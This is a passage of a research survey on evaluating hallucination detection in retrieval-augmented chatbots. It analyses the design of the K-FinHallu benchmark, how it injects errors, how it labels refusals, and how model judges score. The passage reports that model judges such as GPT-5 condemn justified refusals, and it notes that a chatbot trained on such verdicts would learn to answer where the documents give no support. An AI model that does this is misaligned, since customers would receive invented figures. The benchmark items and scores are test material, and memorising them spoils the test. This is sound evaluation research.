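Small edits make the test harder and the results easier to interpret. If the corrupted response has the same length and tone as the original, a model can use little except meaning to tell them apart. If it accepts the original and rejects the corrupted response, the designer can attribute the difference to the changed words. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of injected errors, adds that the designer knows exactly where each error is, and so gets labels for individual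 phrases as well as for whole responses.

A small edit may fail to make the answer wrong. For example, an editor could replace "seven years" with "84 months", or "at most" with "up to", without changing the meaning.

Models also follow editing instructions loosely. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning in several languages, only 49–67% of the edits meant to insert a mistake by a single substitution did so. Most of the others stayed close to the original, but a minority, mostly in Swahili and Bengali, rewrote the text or cut it off.

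Automatic editing can leave a passage unchanged. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) applied editing rules to retrieved passages, and in 418 test cases the rule found nothing to change. Number substitution fell furthest short of the requested amount. A benchmark that labeled items by the edit requested rather than the edit made would mark all 418 unchanged cases as corrupted. A word-by-word comparison with the original would easily catch missing and oversized edits, but a reader still has to decide whether the meaning changed.

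Cho and colleagues asked annotators and a model judge to rate the edited replies on two three-point scales. Appropriateness measures whether the edit produced the intended type of error, and naturalness measures whether the reply still fits the conversation. The table compares their agreement on these scales with their agreement on the originals.

| Judgment | Agreement between annotators | Agreement between annotators and model |
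|---|---|---|
| The original reply is correct | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The edit produced the intended error | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The edited reply reads naturally | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Part of the drop comes from the different scales, because raters agree more easily on a yes-or-no question than on three grades. This difference does not explain why the model matched the annotators on the originals but fell behind them on the edits. The figures are also rough, since they come from 40 sampled items.

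The lower agreement matters most for K-FinHallu's training data, where the model judge alone decided which edits to keep. The judge passed 85.2% of the dialogues, probably including some with failed edits. For the test set, annotators reviewed every edited turn and revised the faulty ones.

### How the editing model affects difficulty

Cho and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, corrupt the same faithful dialogues for the test set. The share of corrupted responses that a model detected could depend heavily on which of the two had written them:

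| Corruption | GPT-5, on edits by GPT-4o | GPT-5, on edits by Gemini | Gemini-2.5-Pro, on edits by GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Pro, on edits by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Unverifiable | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Irrelevant | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The two editors wrote different kinds of irrelevant answers. GPT-4o tended to stray from the topic, while Gemini used a neighbouring fact from the same document. For example, when a customer asked when the monitoring of certain preparations would begin, Gemini's version gave the date the regulation took effect, which came from the same timeline. In the bank example, GPT-4o might write "You can apply at any branch", and Gemini "The minimum term is one year." The second reply is much easier to mistake for an answer because it gives a length of time and comes from the right sheet.

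Models' familiarity with their own writing does not seem to explain the gap, since Gemini-2.5-Flash detected 93% of GPT-4o's irrelevant responses but only 68% of its own. The choice of editing model made almost no difference to how hard contradictions were to detect, where the editor could change only a word or two. Difficulty seems to depend more on the editing model when the instructions leave it more freedom.

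However, the samples are small. The reported rates imply that GPT-4o wrote 40 of the irrelevant responses and Gemini wrote 37. The two editors may also have worked on different turns of the dialogues. False acceptances give a rough idea of how much chance and the choice of turns matter, because the designer makes them by swapping passages and no model edits the reply. Gemini-2.5-Pro detected 95% of them in GPT-4o's half of the test and 74% in Gemini's, with about 20 items in each. This 21-point gap is nearly as large as its 25-point gap on irrelevant responses. GPT-5's 41-point gap is much harder to explain by chance or the choice of turns.

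Changing the editor does not always change the results. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of false claims in scientific peer reviews, trained detectors on errors injected by Qwen3-32B and tested them on errors injected by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, shifted by an average of only 0.01–0.02 on one of three tasks and generally by no more than 0.05 on the other two. These detectors had learned the benchmark's error types in training, which may have made them less sensitive to the editor than the untrained models in the table. An average over all error types could also hide a large change in one of them, so designers should report results by editor and by error type.

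### Wording the refusal

K-FinHallu uses one fixed string for every refusal, true or false, so a model can't tell the two apart by length, tone or politeness and has to examine the context. The reported rates imply 52 refusals of each kind, so a model that labels every refusal the same way gets half of them right.

The fixed string makes refusals too easy to recognise. A model trained on the benchmark can learn to look only for that string and may miss a refusal such as "I couldn't find that, but your branch may know." Real refusals also tend to include other content. Developers have a reason to add a short explanation, because Nahar and colleagues found that it can make users more satisfied. However, the explanation can be wrong even when the decision to refuse is right.

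A designer who varies the wording has to decide in advance how to label replies like these:

| Response | Context with the product sheet | Context without it |
|---|---|---|
| "The documents do not give the maximum term." | False refusal | True refusal |
| "The documents do not give the maximum, but the interest rate stays fixed." | False refusal with a supported fact | True refusal with a supported fact |
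| "It is probably seven years, but please check with the bank." | Correct, but needlessly unsure | False acceptance under a strict rule |
| "I can't say, because the bank does not offer this loan." | False refusal with a false reason | Correct decision with a false reason |

The hedged reply is the most troublesome. It warns the customer with "probably" but still gives a figure that the documents do not support. Under the strict rule of these benchmarks, it should count as a false acceptance, although a grader who sees "please check with the bank" might well record a refusal. The reply with a false reason needs separate marks for the decision and the explanation. RefusalBench already requires both to be right.

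In *The HalluRAG Dataset*, Ridder and Schilling (2024) labelled free-form model responses, so they could not rely on a fixed string. GPT-4o answered four yes-or-no questions about each sentence: whether it conflicts with the source, whether the source supports it, whether it contains factual information, and whether it gives no clear answer. A fixed rule then converted each combination of answers into "hallucinated", "not hallucinated" or "invalid", depending on whether the context was answerable. This method handles any wording, but it could mark both a plain refusal and an evasive remark as giving no clear answer.

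For a judging test, a reasonable compromise is to write a dozen refusals and pair each one equally often with answerable and unanswerable contexts. The wording still doesn't reveal the label, but the model has to understand the refusal. Keeping the fixed string for some items would show how much the varied wording lowers performance.

### Errors from models' own answers

A benchmark can also use errors that models made without being prompted to. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *RAGTruth* because artificial errors can differ substantially from natural ones. They gave 2,965 tasks to each of six models from 2023 and collected 17,790 responses. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third review settled cases where they differed considerably.

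In one error, a model merged two statements about pregnancy scans. The source recommends a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 and gives weeks 24 to 30 as the best time for pictures, but the model gave weeks 20 to 32 as the best time. Both numbers are in the source, so checking for unfamiliar figures would not catch the error. An editor could produce the same error, since Cho and colleagues allow theirs to take a conflicting figure from the context, but it could just as easily choose a number that does not appear there.

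Niu and colleagues' error types overlap only partly with K-FinHallu's. Their types separate conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and evident cases from subtle ones, but none covers a reply that misses the question or an unnecessary refusal.

The main difficulty with natural errors is finding them all. Niu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses, but both could have missed the same error. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that a later re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth responses raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. They then rechecked all 2,675 responses in the evaluation set. A language model's labels differed from the original ones for 1,546 responses, which two authors then reviewed. This raised the number of responses labelled as containing errors to 1.68 times the original count.

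Some of the overlooked errors are clear. One source reports 100 sick people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, which a model turned into "100 passengers and 5 crew". A model that flagged this sentence as wrong would have lost points under the original labels. Other errors are debatable, such as calling a country a "common route" when the source only describes it as the easiest place to enter another country. The new labels may also favour certain detectors, because people reviewed only the cases that a language model had flagged. Yu and colleagues used these labels to evaluate their own detector, which is also built on a language model.

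Ridder and Schilling reduced the labelling work by controlling the context. They took sentences from Wikipedia that were newer than the models' training data and had GPT-4o write a question for each. They gave Llama-2 and Mistral models every question twice, once with the relevant passage and once with an unrelated one. GPT-4o labelled the sentences in the responses and matched human labels on 97.8% of a sample of 274. The unrelated passages come from other articles, so they are much easier to dismiss than hard negatives.

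HalluRAG's labels are also coarser than RAGTruth's because they apply to whole sentences. For *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) needed a label for every word or piece of a word, so they had to count everything in a hallucinated sentence as an error, including the correct parts.

Some benchmarks of this kind would count as semi-natural in the terminology of *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026). The models produce the errors themselves, but the designer sets up conditions that make errors more likely, for instance by withholding the context. The resulting test is controlled but overrepresents the kinds of errors those conditions provoke.

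### Errors made to order

The argument for injecting errors is largely practical. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* notes that natural errors are infrequent, appear unpredictably, vary across models and are costly to label. In K-FinHallu, Cho and colleagues let two models write their own replies, and only 35 of 808 were contradictory, unverifiable or irrelevant. At that rate, they would have had to label more than 7,000 responses to match the 313 corrupted replies of these types in the test set. Only three of the 35 were irrelevant, too few to test that type of error.

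Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, set an early pattern for producing errors in bulk. They gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and the source, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer. One example in their instructions changed "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". To keep length from giving the wrong answer away, they let it be only about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT wrote two versions of each wrong answer and, when prompted again, chose the more convincing one. This produced 30,000 examples, a third of them for question answering.

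In the selection step, Li and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to pick the "best and correct" answer of the two. If one of the supposedly wrong answers was actually right, ChatGPT would tend to choose it, and the benchmark would mislabel it as a hallucination.

In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) made similar material to train detectors. For each question and document, a model writes a wrong answer, a statement from the document that does not answer the question, and a new question that the document cannot answer. In their example, the question is the nationality of the folk singer Ewan MacColl's wife, who was American. The wrong answer is that she is British, and the irrelevant statement is that she has lived in Britain for over 30 years. Both come from the same sentence of the document, much like Gemini's difficult edits in K-FinHallu.

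Training data can tolerate more mistakes than test data. A detector trained on tens of thousands of examples can still work despite some wrong labels, but K-FinHallu has only 77 irrelevant responses, so each wrong label changes the score for that type by more than a percentage point.

### Whether results on injected errors carry over

Belikova and Rykov warn that good performance on synthetic errors does not necessarily transfer to natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) supports this: detectors scored considerably lower on RAG benchmarks with natural errors than on HaluEval. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as context length, so the origin of the errors may not explain the whole gap.

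*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) presents HaluEval as the hard case instead. The researchers tested detectors that measure how similar a response is in meaning to its source. When the errors were answers swapped between unrelated questions, the detectors raised no false alarms. On HaluEval, they flagged every faithful answer as well. The paper calls HaluEval's errors "real", although ChatGPT wrote them on request. HaluEval is therefore the easy artificial case in one study and the difficult real case in another, which suggests that "synthetic" is too broad a category. An answer taken from another question and an answer with a changed qualifier are both synthetic, but they test very different abilities.

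Detectors trained on synthetic errors can find natural ones, but they may also flag sound text. HalluPeer searched 1,161 real peer reviews and found only 20 genuine errors. Its best detector caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the sound material, which would be about 250 false alarms if that rate applies to whole reviews. In *Lost in Speech* (2026), detectors trained on synthetic Russian and Kazakh texts did at least as well on real ones. Their scores on the synthetic data still overstated how well they could check facts, because a language model wrote all the false texts and people wrote all the true ones, so the detectors could tell them apart by style alone.

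Injected errors also come in different proportions from natural ones. Cho and colleagues compared their types with 224 confirmed hallucinations from a financial chatbot in use:

| Error | Share of K-FinHallu's 404 errors | Share of the chatbot's 224 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 39% | 20% |
| Unverifiable | 19% | 37% |
| Irrelevant | 19% | 9% |
| False refusal | 13% | 5% |
| False acceptance | 10% | 29% |

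The chatbot made all five kinds of error, which is good evidence that the categories are realistic. But invented details accounted for 73 of its 224 errors, and changed qualifiers for only one. K-FinHallu gives contradictions about twice the weight they had in this service, and false acceptances about a third of the weight they had, so Cho and colleagues describe their benchmark as a controlled stress test. A bank choosing a detector for its own chatbot should look at the score for each type and give most weight to the errors its chatbot makes.

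## Giving a model ready-made pairings to judge, and reading each result

In a judging test, the model under test is the judge of a prepared response. One correct label proves little, because a judge can often reach it by a rule that involves no reading. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how far the wording of a prompt sways model judges, reports three flaws in its own design that came to light when the researchers asked what a heuristic with no understanding would score. Because of one flaw, a judge that always gave the same answer would have seemed to have a strong preference between prompts. It is worth asking the same question about each of the six pairings:

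| Pairing | What a correct verdict requires | A lazy rule that also works | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable context, original response | Finding the sentence that supports "seven years" | Approve every answer | The judge missed the passage or wants closer wording than it needs |
| Answerable context, corrupted response | Comparing "nine years" with the passage, and the reply with the question | Reject every answer | The judge checked the subject but not the detail |
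| Answerable context, refusal | Finding an answer that the response does not mention | Condemn every refusal | The judge missed the passage or treats refusing as always safe |
| Unanswerable context, original response | Seeing that no passage supports "seven years" | Reject every answer | The judge took a related passage for evidence or relied on memorised knowledge |
| Unanswerable context, refusal | Establishing that none of the ten passages answers the question | Approve every refusal | The judge took a related passage for an answer or treats refusing as a failure |
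| Unanswerable context, corrupted response (unused in K-FinHallu) | Seeing that no passage supports "nine years" | Reject every answer | The judge took a related passage for evidence |

Refusals are harder to judge than answers. If the answer is "seven years", the judge can search the passages for that figure and reject the response if none contains it, without deciding whether the passages answer the question in some other way. A refusal gives the judge nothing to search for, so to label it correctly, the judge has to work out whether the customer's question has an answer anywhere in the context.

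Each lazy rule fails on another row of the table, but a reader who sees only one row's score won't notice. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, give an example from fact-checking, where a model decides whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96.3% of a set of difficult cases where the evidence left the claim open. However, on the main test it gave that verdict for 45.3% of claims, although the evidence left only 34.5% open. After training on a balanced mix of examples, the model recognised fewer of the difficult cases (85.6%), but it was a better judge because it stopped overusing the verdict and identified refuted claims much more reliably.

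### Comparing pairings that differ in one respect

Let A(context, response) be the share of pairings of that kind that the judge approves. Three differences are then more informative than any single row:

- **Evidence contrast for answers** = A(answerable, original) − A(unanswerable, original)
- **Evidence contrast for refusals** = A(unanswerable, refusal) − A(answerable, refusal)
- **Response contrast** = A(answerable, original) − A(answerable, corrupted)

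A perfect judge scores 1 on all three contrasts. The two evidence contrasts test whether the judge detects missing evidence. Only the context changes in them, so a judge that ignores the context scores 0. The response contrast tests whether the judge compares the response with the passages and the question. The context stays the same, so a judge that only works out whether the question is answerable scores 0.

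Researchers in fact-checking have used the first contrast for some years. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) tested whether models notice when information disappears from the evidence for a claim. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, have the model judge a claim and cite its evidence, then delete the cited sentences and ask again. They define immediate sensitivity as

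1 − a₁ / a₀

where a₀ is the model's accuracy with all the evidence and a₁ is its accuracy after the deletion, still measured against the original labels. A model that depends on its evidence should withdraw its verdict, so a₁ should be close to 0 and the sensitivity close to 100%.

After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B correctly labelled 96.2% of the claims in FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia, when given complete evidence. Its immediate sensitivity was only 10.75%, meaning that it kept about nine-tenths of its accuracy when the sentences it had cited were removed. Some of that accuracy may be legitimate, because another sentence in the same article can support the claim. But when Deng and colleagues trained the model on each claim both with and without its evidence, sensitivity rose to 99.06%, while accuracy barely changed, at 95.7%. The second model therefore relied on the evidence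 far more, although the two were almost equally accurate when the evidence was complete.

If two contexts differ in more than whether a needed fact is present, a model may change its verdict for some other reason. Qiu and colleagues compared a model's verdicts on 114 claims, first with sufficient evidence and then with insufficient evidence, and found that its confidence in the original label fell. They warn that the two sets of passages can also differ in length, style and specificity, so the fall may not be due to insufficiency alone. The same caution applies to K-FinHallu's hard negatives.

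### K-FinHallu's classes and overall results

Cho and colleagues tested 12 models on the pairings in three ways. In the two-way test, the model judges only whether a response is a hallucination, which they define broadly as any incorrect behaviour. In the four-way test, it labels the response Faithful Answer, Hallucination, False Refusal or True Refusal. In the six-way test, it chooses one of the five error types or "No Hallucination".

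Based on the reported accuracies and error counts, the 808 samples appear to consist of 352 faithful answers, 352 hallucinations, 52 false refusals and 52 true refusals. The hallucinations are 313 corrupted responses and 39 false acceptances. These numbers fit a design that matches each corrupted response or false acceptance with a faithful answer, and each false refusal with a true refusal.

This reconstruction gives 91 unanswerable samples, or 11.3% of the test, while the paper states 9.7%. The stated figure corresponds to 78 samples, exactly twice the number of false acceptances, so it may be based on 39 true refusals instead of 52. GPT-5's accuracy of 0.346 on true refusals rules out 39, because it matches 18 out of 52 and no whole number out of 39 gives the same result.

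In the two-way test, Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest F1 score at 0.860, followed by Gemini-2.5-Pro at 0.849 and GPT-5 at 0.823. Since half the samples are errors, a judge that calls everything a hallucination would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. That F1 is higher than two of the tested models' scores and just below Llama-3.1-8B's 0.674. Llama-3.1-8B found 96% of the errors but, based on its precision, also flagged about 88% of the correct responses.

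Qwen3-8B was one of the two models with an F1 below 0.667. It flagged only 53% of the errors but raised few false alarms, and its accuracy was 0.720, compared with 0.5 for the constant judge. F1 on this test heavily rewards flagging too much, so it is best read alongside accuracy.

The four-way results are more informative, especially about refusals. The last two rows are versions of Qwen3-8B that Cho and colleagues trained on K-FinHallu's training data.

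| Judge | False refusal | True refusal | Average for refusals | Faithful answer | Hallucination | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 0.000 | 0.942 | 0.471 | 0.727 | 0.514 | 0.601 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.000 | 0.942 | 0.471 | 0.781 | 0.670 | 0.693 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.490 | 0.986 | 0.446 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.654 | 0.596 | 0.625 | 0.969 | 0.551 | 0.743 |
| GPT-4o | 0.096 | 0.654 | 0.375 | 0.835 | 0.642 | 0.692 |
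| GPT-5 | 0.904 | 0.346 | 0.625 | 0.969 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.808 | 0.538 | 0.673 | 0.946 | 0.795 | 0.845 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.769 | 0.596 | 0.683 | 0.940 | 0.815 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 0.173 | 0.692 | 0.433 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with a rationale | 0.654 | 0.846 | 0.750 | 0.972 | 0.864 | 0.896 |

Refusals make up only 13% of the samples, so a judge can do badly on them and still score well overall. GPT-5 had the highest overall accuracy of the untrained models, although it mislabelled about two-thirds of the true refusals.

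### Telling false refusals from true ones

Llama-3.1-70B correctly labelled 49 of the 52 true refusals but none of the 52 false ones. Its average of 0.471 is not evidence of even a weak ability to tell them apart, because a judge can expect to average up to 0.5 without reading the context. For example, a judge that approves every refusal scores 1 on true refusals and 0 on false ones, and a judge that rejects every refusal gets the reverse.

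GPT-5's scores of 0.904 and 0.346 average 0.625, so it made some use of the passages, but it was heavily biased towards judging refusals to be wrong. Qwen3-32B has the same average with almost no bias. With 52 items in each class, small differences between models mean little, but the 56-point gap between GPT-5's two scores is far too large to be noise.

Counting the questions for which a judge labels both refusals correctly is stricter than averaging its accuracy on the two. If a judge's accuracies on the two halves of a set of matched pairs are a and b, the share of pairs with both halves right is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. The equal class sizes in K-FinHallu suggest that its refusals are matched. If they are, GPT-5 labelled both correctly for 25% to 35% of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B for none, and the Qwen3-8B trained with a rationale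 for 50% to 65%.

Some widely used measures have the same flaws as the two lazy judges. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that if faithfulness means only that nothing is invented, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes the opposite problem in RAGAS, a toolkit for scoring RAG systems. The RAGAS faithfulness measure treats everything the context does not state as unsupported, including "I don't have that information". A developer could therefore judge the same cautious chatbot flawless or unreliable, depending on the measure.

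Judges also leaned against refusals in a different kind of test. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) showed judges a refusal and a substantive answer to the same question and asked which was better. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit only for choosing correctly both times, so random choices would score 25%. OpenAI's o1 scored 96.0% when the context contained the answer and 48.4% when it did not, which made the refusal the correct choice. Skywork-70B, a model trained for judging, scored 82.4% and 11.2%. A judge that always preferred the substantive answer would score 100% and 0%, a higher average than Skywork-70B's.

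Xu and colleagues suspect that judges favour responses with concrete content and that training models to judge can strengthen this preference. Their answerable and unanswerable questions come from different datasets, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap. K-FinHallu avoids this problem if its refusals are matched, and GPT-5 showed the same tendency there.

If the bank used GPT-5 to screen its chatbot's replies and blocked every reply labelled as an error, it would lose about two-thirds of the chatbot's justified refusals, going by the four-way results. If the bank also trained the chatbot on those verdicts, the chatbot would learn to answer when it should refuse.

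Llama-3.1-70B's score of 0.000 may make it look worse than it is. In the two-way test, it flagged 45 of the 52 false refusals as hallucinations, only one fewer than GPT-5. Cho and colleagues say that open models like this one predict one type of refusal almost exclusively in the four-way test. Llama may have labeled some false refusals "Hallucination" there, which would earn no credit but would show that it detected a problem. Or its labels may depend on how the question is asked. If it also flagged most true refusals in the two-way test, it only switched from accepting all refusals to rejecting them all. Only a full count of its labels in both tests would settle this.

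The same issue applies to GPT-4o's figures. It labelled only 5 false refusals correctly in the four-way test but flagged 47 in the two-way test. Its average of 0.375 is lower than either lazy judge's, probably because it labelled many of the false refusals "Hallucination".

### False acceptances and the label "unverifiable"

The four-way test cannot show how well a judge detects false acceptances, because it puts them in the same class as corrupted responses. A judge that missed all 39 false acceptances could still label 313 of the 352 hallucinations correctly and score 0.889, higher than any model in the table. The other two tests report false acceptances separately.

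In the two-way test, GPT-4o flagged all 39 and GPT-5 flagged 32. But GPT-4o also flagged about 35% of the correct responses, compared with 11% for GPT-5, so its higher count does not make it the better judge. In the six-way test, GPT-5 rejected 36 of the 39 under one label or another and flagged at most about 15 of the 352 faithful answers. It therefore scores close to 0.9 on the evidence contrast for answers.

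In the same six-way test, GPT-5 was much worse at telling false refusals from true ones. It chose "False Refusal" for 45 of the 52 false refusals, but also for 29 of the responses that were not errors. These 29 are almost certainly true refusals, since the label makes no sense for an answer. So GPT-5 labeled 87% of refusals as false when the evidence was present and 56% when it was missing.

Cho and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 and the Gemini models treat refusing as a bad sign in itself. The models may instead overestimate what the passages can answer. A judge that wrongly treats the page on applications as answering the customer's question will mark a justified refusal as an error. It can still reject "seven years", because that figure is not on the page. So a judge can do well on false acceptances and still misjudge whether the question is answerable.

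GPT-5 labeled 22 of the false acceptances "False Acceptance", 11 "Unverifiable", 3 "Contradictory" and 3 "No Hallucination". The prompt sorts the labels into two groups and offers "Unverifiable" only when the documents contain enough evidence to answer the question. The 11 "Unverifiable" labels are therefore errors under the test's rules, and each implies that GPT-5 mistook an unanswerable context for an answerable one.

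The definitions overlap, though. The prompt describes an unverifiable response as one that includes information the documents cannot verify, and "seven years" fits that description when the product sheet is missing. A judge that used the descriptions without first deciding which group applied would have good reason to choose "unverifiable". Either label would work equally well for a bank, which would block the reply in both cases.

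How one reads these 11 labels changes the picture of GPT-5:

- If they come from the overlap, GPT-5 recognised the missing evidence in up to 33 of 39 cases. Its harshness towards true refusals would then need a separate explanation, such as a dislike of refusals.
- If they are real errors, GPT-5 failed to recognise an unanswerable context in 17 of 39 cases, or 44%. This is not far from the 56% of true refusals that it condemned, and one weakness could explain both.

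Gemini-2.5-Pro's results fit the second reading even better. By the same count, it failed to recognise 16 of the 39 unanswerable contexts (41%) and rejected 22 of the 52 true refusals (42%). The samples are too small to settle which reading is right, and the two rates could match by coincidence. A designer could find out by asking the judge separately whether the context answers the question and whether it supports the response. This would also remove the overlap, because "seven years" would be an unsupported response to an unanswerable question.

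The three "Contradictory" labels look like a different mistake. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks claims in encyclopedia articles written by a model, warns that a naive judge confuses evidence that does not mention a claim with evidence that refutes it. Its prompt therefore includes a strict rule against this and three worked examples, while K-FinHallu's prompt has only definitions. The labels could also have a better basis, for example if one of the hard negatives gave the term of a different loan and the judge applied that figure to the home-improvement loan.

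### Reading errors on corrupted responses

GPT-5 labeled 24 of the 158 contradictory responses correct and another 20 unverifiable. An "unverifiable" label can mean that the judge detected a problem but missed the decisive passage. For example, a judge that overlooks the product sheet will find "nine years" unsupported but miss that the sheet contradicts it. Overlooking the earlier dialogue could lead to the same label.

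Detection also depends on the kind of edit. Cho and colleagues sorted the contradictions that GPT-4o had written by type and compared how well Qwen3 models of different sizes caught them. Larger models missed fewer changed numbers and qualifiers, but they were hardly better at spotting swapped financial terms. Spotting a change from "seven" to "nine" takes no financial knowledge, but noticing that a reply has exchanged one repayment method for another requires knowing that the two terms mean different things. A judge that misses such swaps may therefore lack financial vocabulary, even if it compares the texts carefully.

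Naming the type of an error is harder than detecting the error. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had nearly the same F1 in the two-way test (0.735 and 0.732), but in the six-way test their average F1 across the error types was 0.133 and 0.492, respectively. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 0.725.

*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) found a similar gap with answers about American company filings. Its detector first decides whether an answer is a hallucination, then names the type. It was right 95.6% of the time on the first step and 56.1% on the second. The detector also receives the correct answer, which a RAG system in use would not have, so the 95.6% is weak evidence of how well it would judge from the context alone.

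In the benchmark Chen and colleagues used, hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0, so a judge could do quite well on the response contrast by rejecting long answers. K-FinHallu's edits change only a few words, which leaves much less room for this shortcut.

### What the sixth pairing would add

The pairing that K-FinHallu leaves out would help to explain why a judge approves a false acceptance. Suppose that the context contains only the page on applications and the judge approves "seven years". It may have mistaken the page for evidence, or it may have remembered the correct term from training. Replacing "seven" with "nine" would help to separate these explanations, because the page supports neither figure and a judge that relies on the page should treat them alike. The useful quantity is

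A(unanswerable, original) − A(unanswerable, corrupted)

A judge that approves both responses equally often is failing to detect the missing evidence. If it approves "seven" much more often than "nine", something outside the passages is influencing it, plausibly memorised knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges grading answers against a supplied reference often follow their own knowledge when it conflicts with the reference. The paper notes that this has not been shown for other tasks, such as fact verification.

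Besides memory, the cause could also be an earlier turn of the conversation that mentions seven years, or an edited reply that reads slightly less naturally. To check, a designer could use single questions about facts newer than the judge's training data. If the judge still preferred the original responses, it would probably be reacting to traces of the editing.

The pairing would take almost no extra work, since Cho and colleagues already have the corrupted responses and a way of making unanswerable contexts. It would work best in the two-way test, because the six-way test would raise the same dispute over whether "nine years" is a "False Acceptance" or "Unverifiable". It would be most useful for judges that approve many false acceptances. GPT-5 approved only 7 of 39 in the two-way test, so there is little to explain in its case.

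### Training a judge to assess answerability first

Cho and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-8B on K-FinHallu's training data, one to output only the label and the other to write a short rationale first, following a fixed template. For a false refusal in the bank example, the second version would write that the document contains the clue "runs for at most seven years", so the question is answerable and the response refuses despite sufficient evidence. For a true refusal, it would write that the document lacks the evidence, so refusing is correct.

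Training on labels alone raised accuracy on hallucinations from 0.446 to 0.764 but did not help the model tell true refusals from false ones. It recognised 36 true refusals, up from 25, but only 9 false ones, down from 26, so it had mainly become more likely to approve refusals. The version trained with the rationale recognised 44 true refusals and 34 false ones. It also reached 0.864 on hallucinations and 0.896 overall, ahead of every untrained model.

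This supports the idea that judges go wrong on refusals because they do not first decide whether the question is answerable. However, the rationale both imposed an order on the decision and quoted the clue text, which showed the model where the answer was. The label-only version never received that information. A third version, trained on the same steps without the quoted clue, would show how much each contributed.

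Two studies suggest that a judge benefits from learning to cite evidence and from training on contexts both with and without it, although the studies used different tasks and very different amounts of data. Both of Deng and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to cite the sentences behind a verdict, but only the one also trained on claims without evidence withdrew its verdict when the evidence was removed. Cho and colleagues' label-only model was trained on both kinds of context but not on citing evidence, and it did badly on refusals.

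The small model's lead over GPT-5 is less impressive because its training examples came from the same procedure as the test, with the same definitions and refusal string, though from different institutions' documents. GPT-5 had only the prompt. The trained model's performance may also depend on the kind of unanswerable context in its training data. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples that replaced the missing evidence with a fixed placeholder, the model got a perfect score on placeholders, but its recognition rate on the difficult cases, with related but insufficient evidence, fell from 96.3% to 1.1%. K-FinHallu trains on hard negatives, which is much better preparation for real searches, but its results do not show how the model would handle a passage with one sentence removed.

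The model can also give the correct label for a wrong reason. It might quote an irrelevant sentence as the clue in the document and still answer "False Refusal". Comparing the quoted clue with the annotated one would be an easy way to find such cases.

### Results for newer judges

The strongest judges in these refusal tests are o1, GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2024 and 2025. No published study appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on matched false and true refusals, so it is unclear whether they still tend to favor answering over refusing.

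Two tests from 2026 cover parts of the problem with newer models. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, published in November, tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 84% of the time on factual texts, where a judge can draw on its own knowledge. The judges also had to find errors in records of AI agents using tools, which requires comparing each step with what came before. The best accuracy on this task was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Checking these records is closer to judging a RAG response, because memorised facts are of little help. But the records are longer and more complicated than a bank's product sheet, and the test includes no refusals.

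*SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unsupported content, tested GPT-5.4-mini on SQuAD 2.0, asking it to judge answerability and responses separately. The model's AUROC was 91.3% for whether a question was answerable and 84.6% for whether a response was a hallucination. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 50%. A small 2026 model can therefore usually identify missing evidence when asked about it directly. However, SQuAD 2.0's answerable and unanswerable items contain different questions, and a judge that recognises missing evidence may still not approve a refusal. Testing a newer judge on K-FinHallu's 104 refusals would be enough to show whether it is as biased as GPT-5.

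## Giving a model paired contexts and letting it write its own response

A judging test shows whether a model can recognise a bad reply, but not what it writes when a customer asks the question. In a paired answering test, the model answers the same question in two separate requests, once with an answerable context and once with an unanswerable one. The instruction stays the same, so only the context changes.

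PFaithBench follows this procedure. The instruction states that the contexts may not support an answer. It tells the model to reason step by step and answer from the contexts alone if they do, and otherwise to write "I don't know" rather than guess. Another language model then grades each response as a correct answer, a wrong answer or a refusal.

### Scoring the two responses together

Leaving aside whether the answers are correct, each question has four possible outcomes:

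| | Refuses the unanswerable context | Answers from the unanswerable context |
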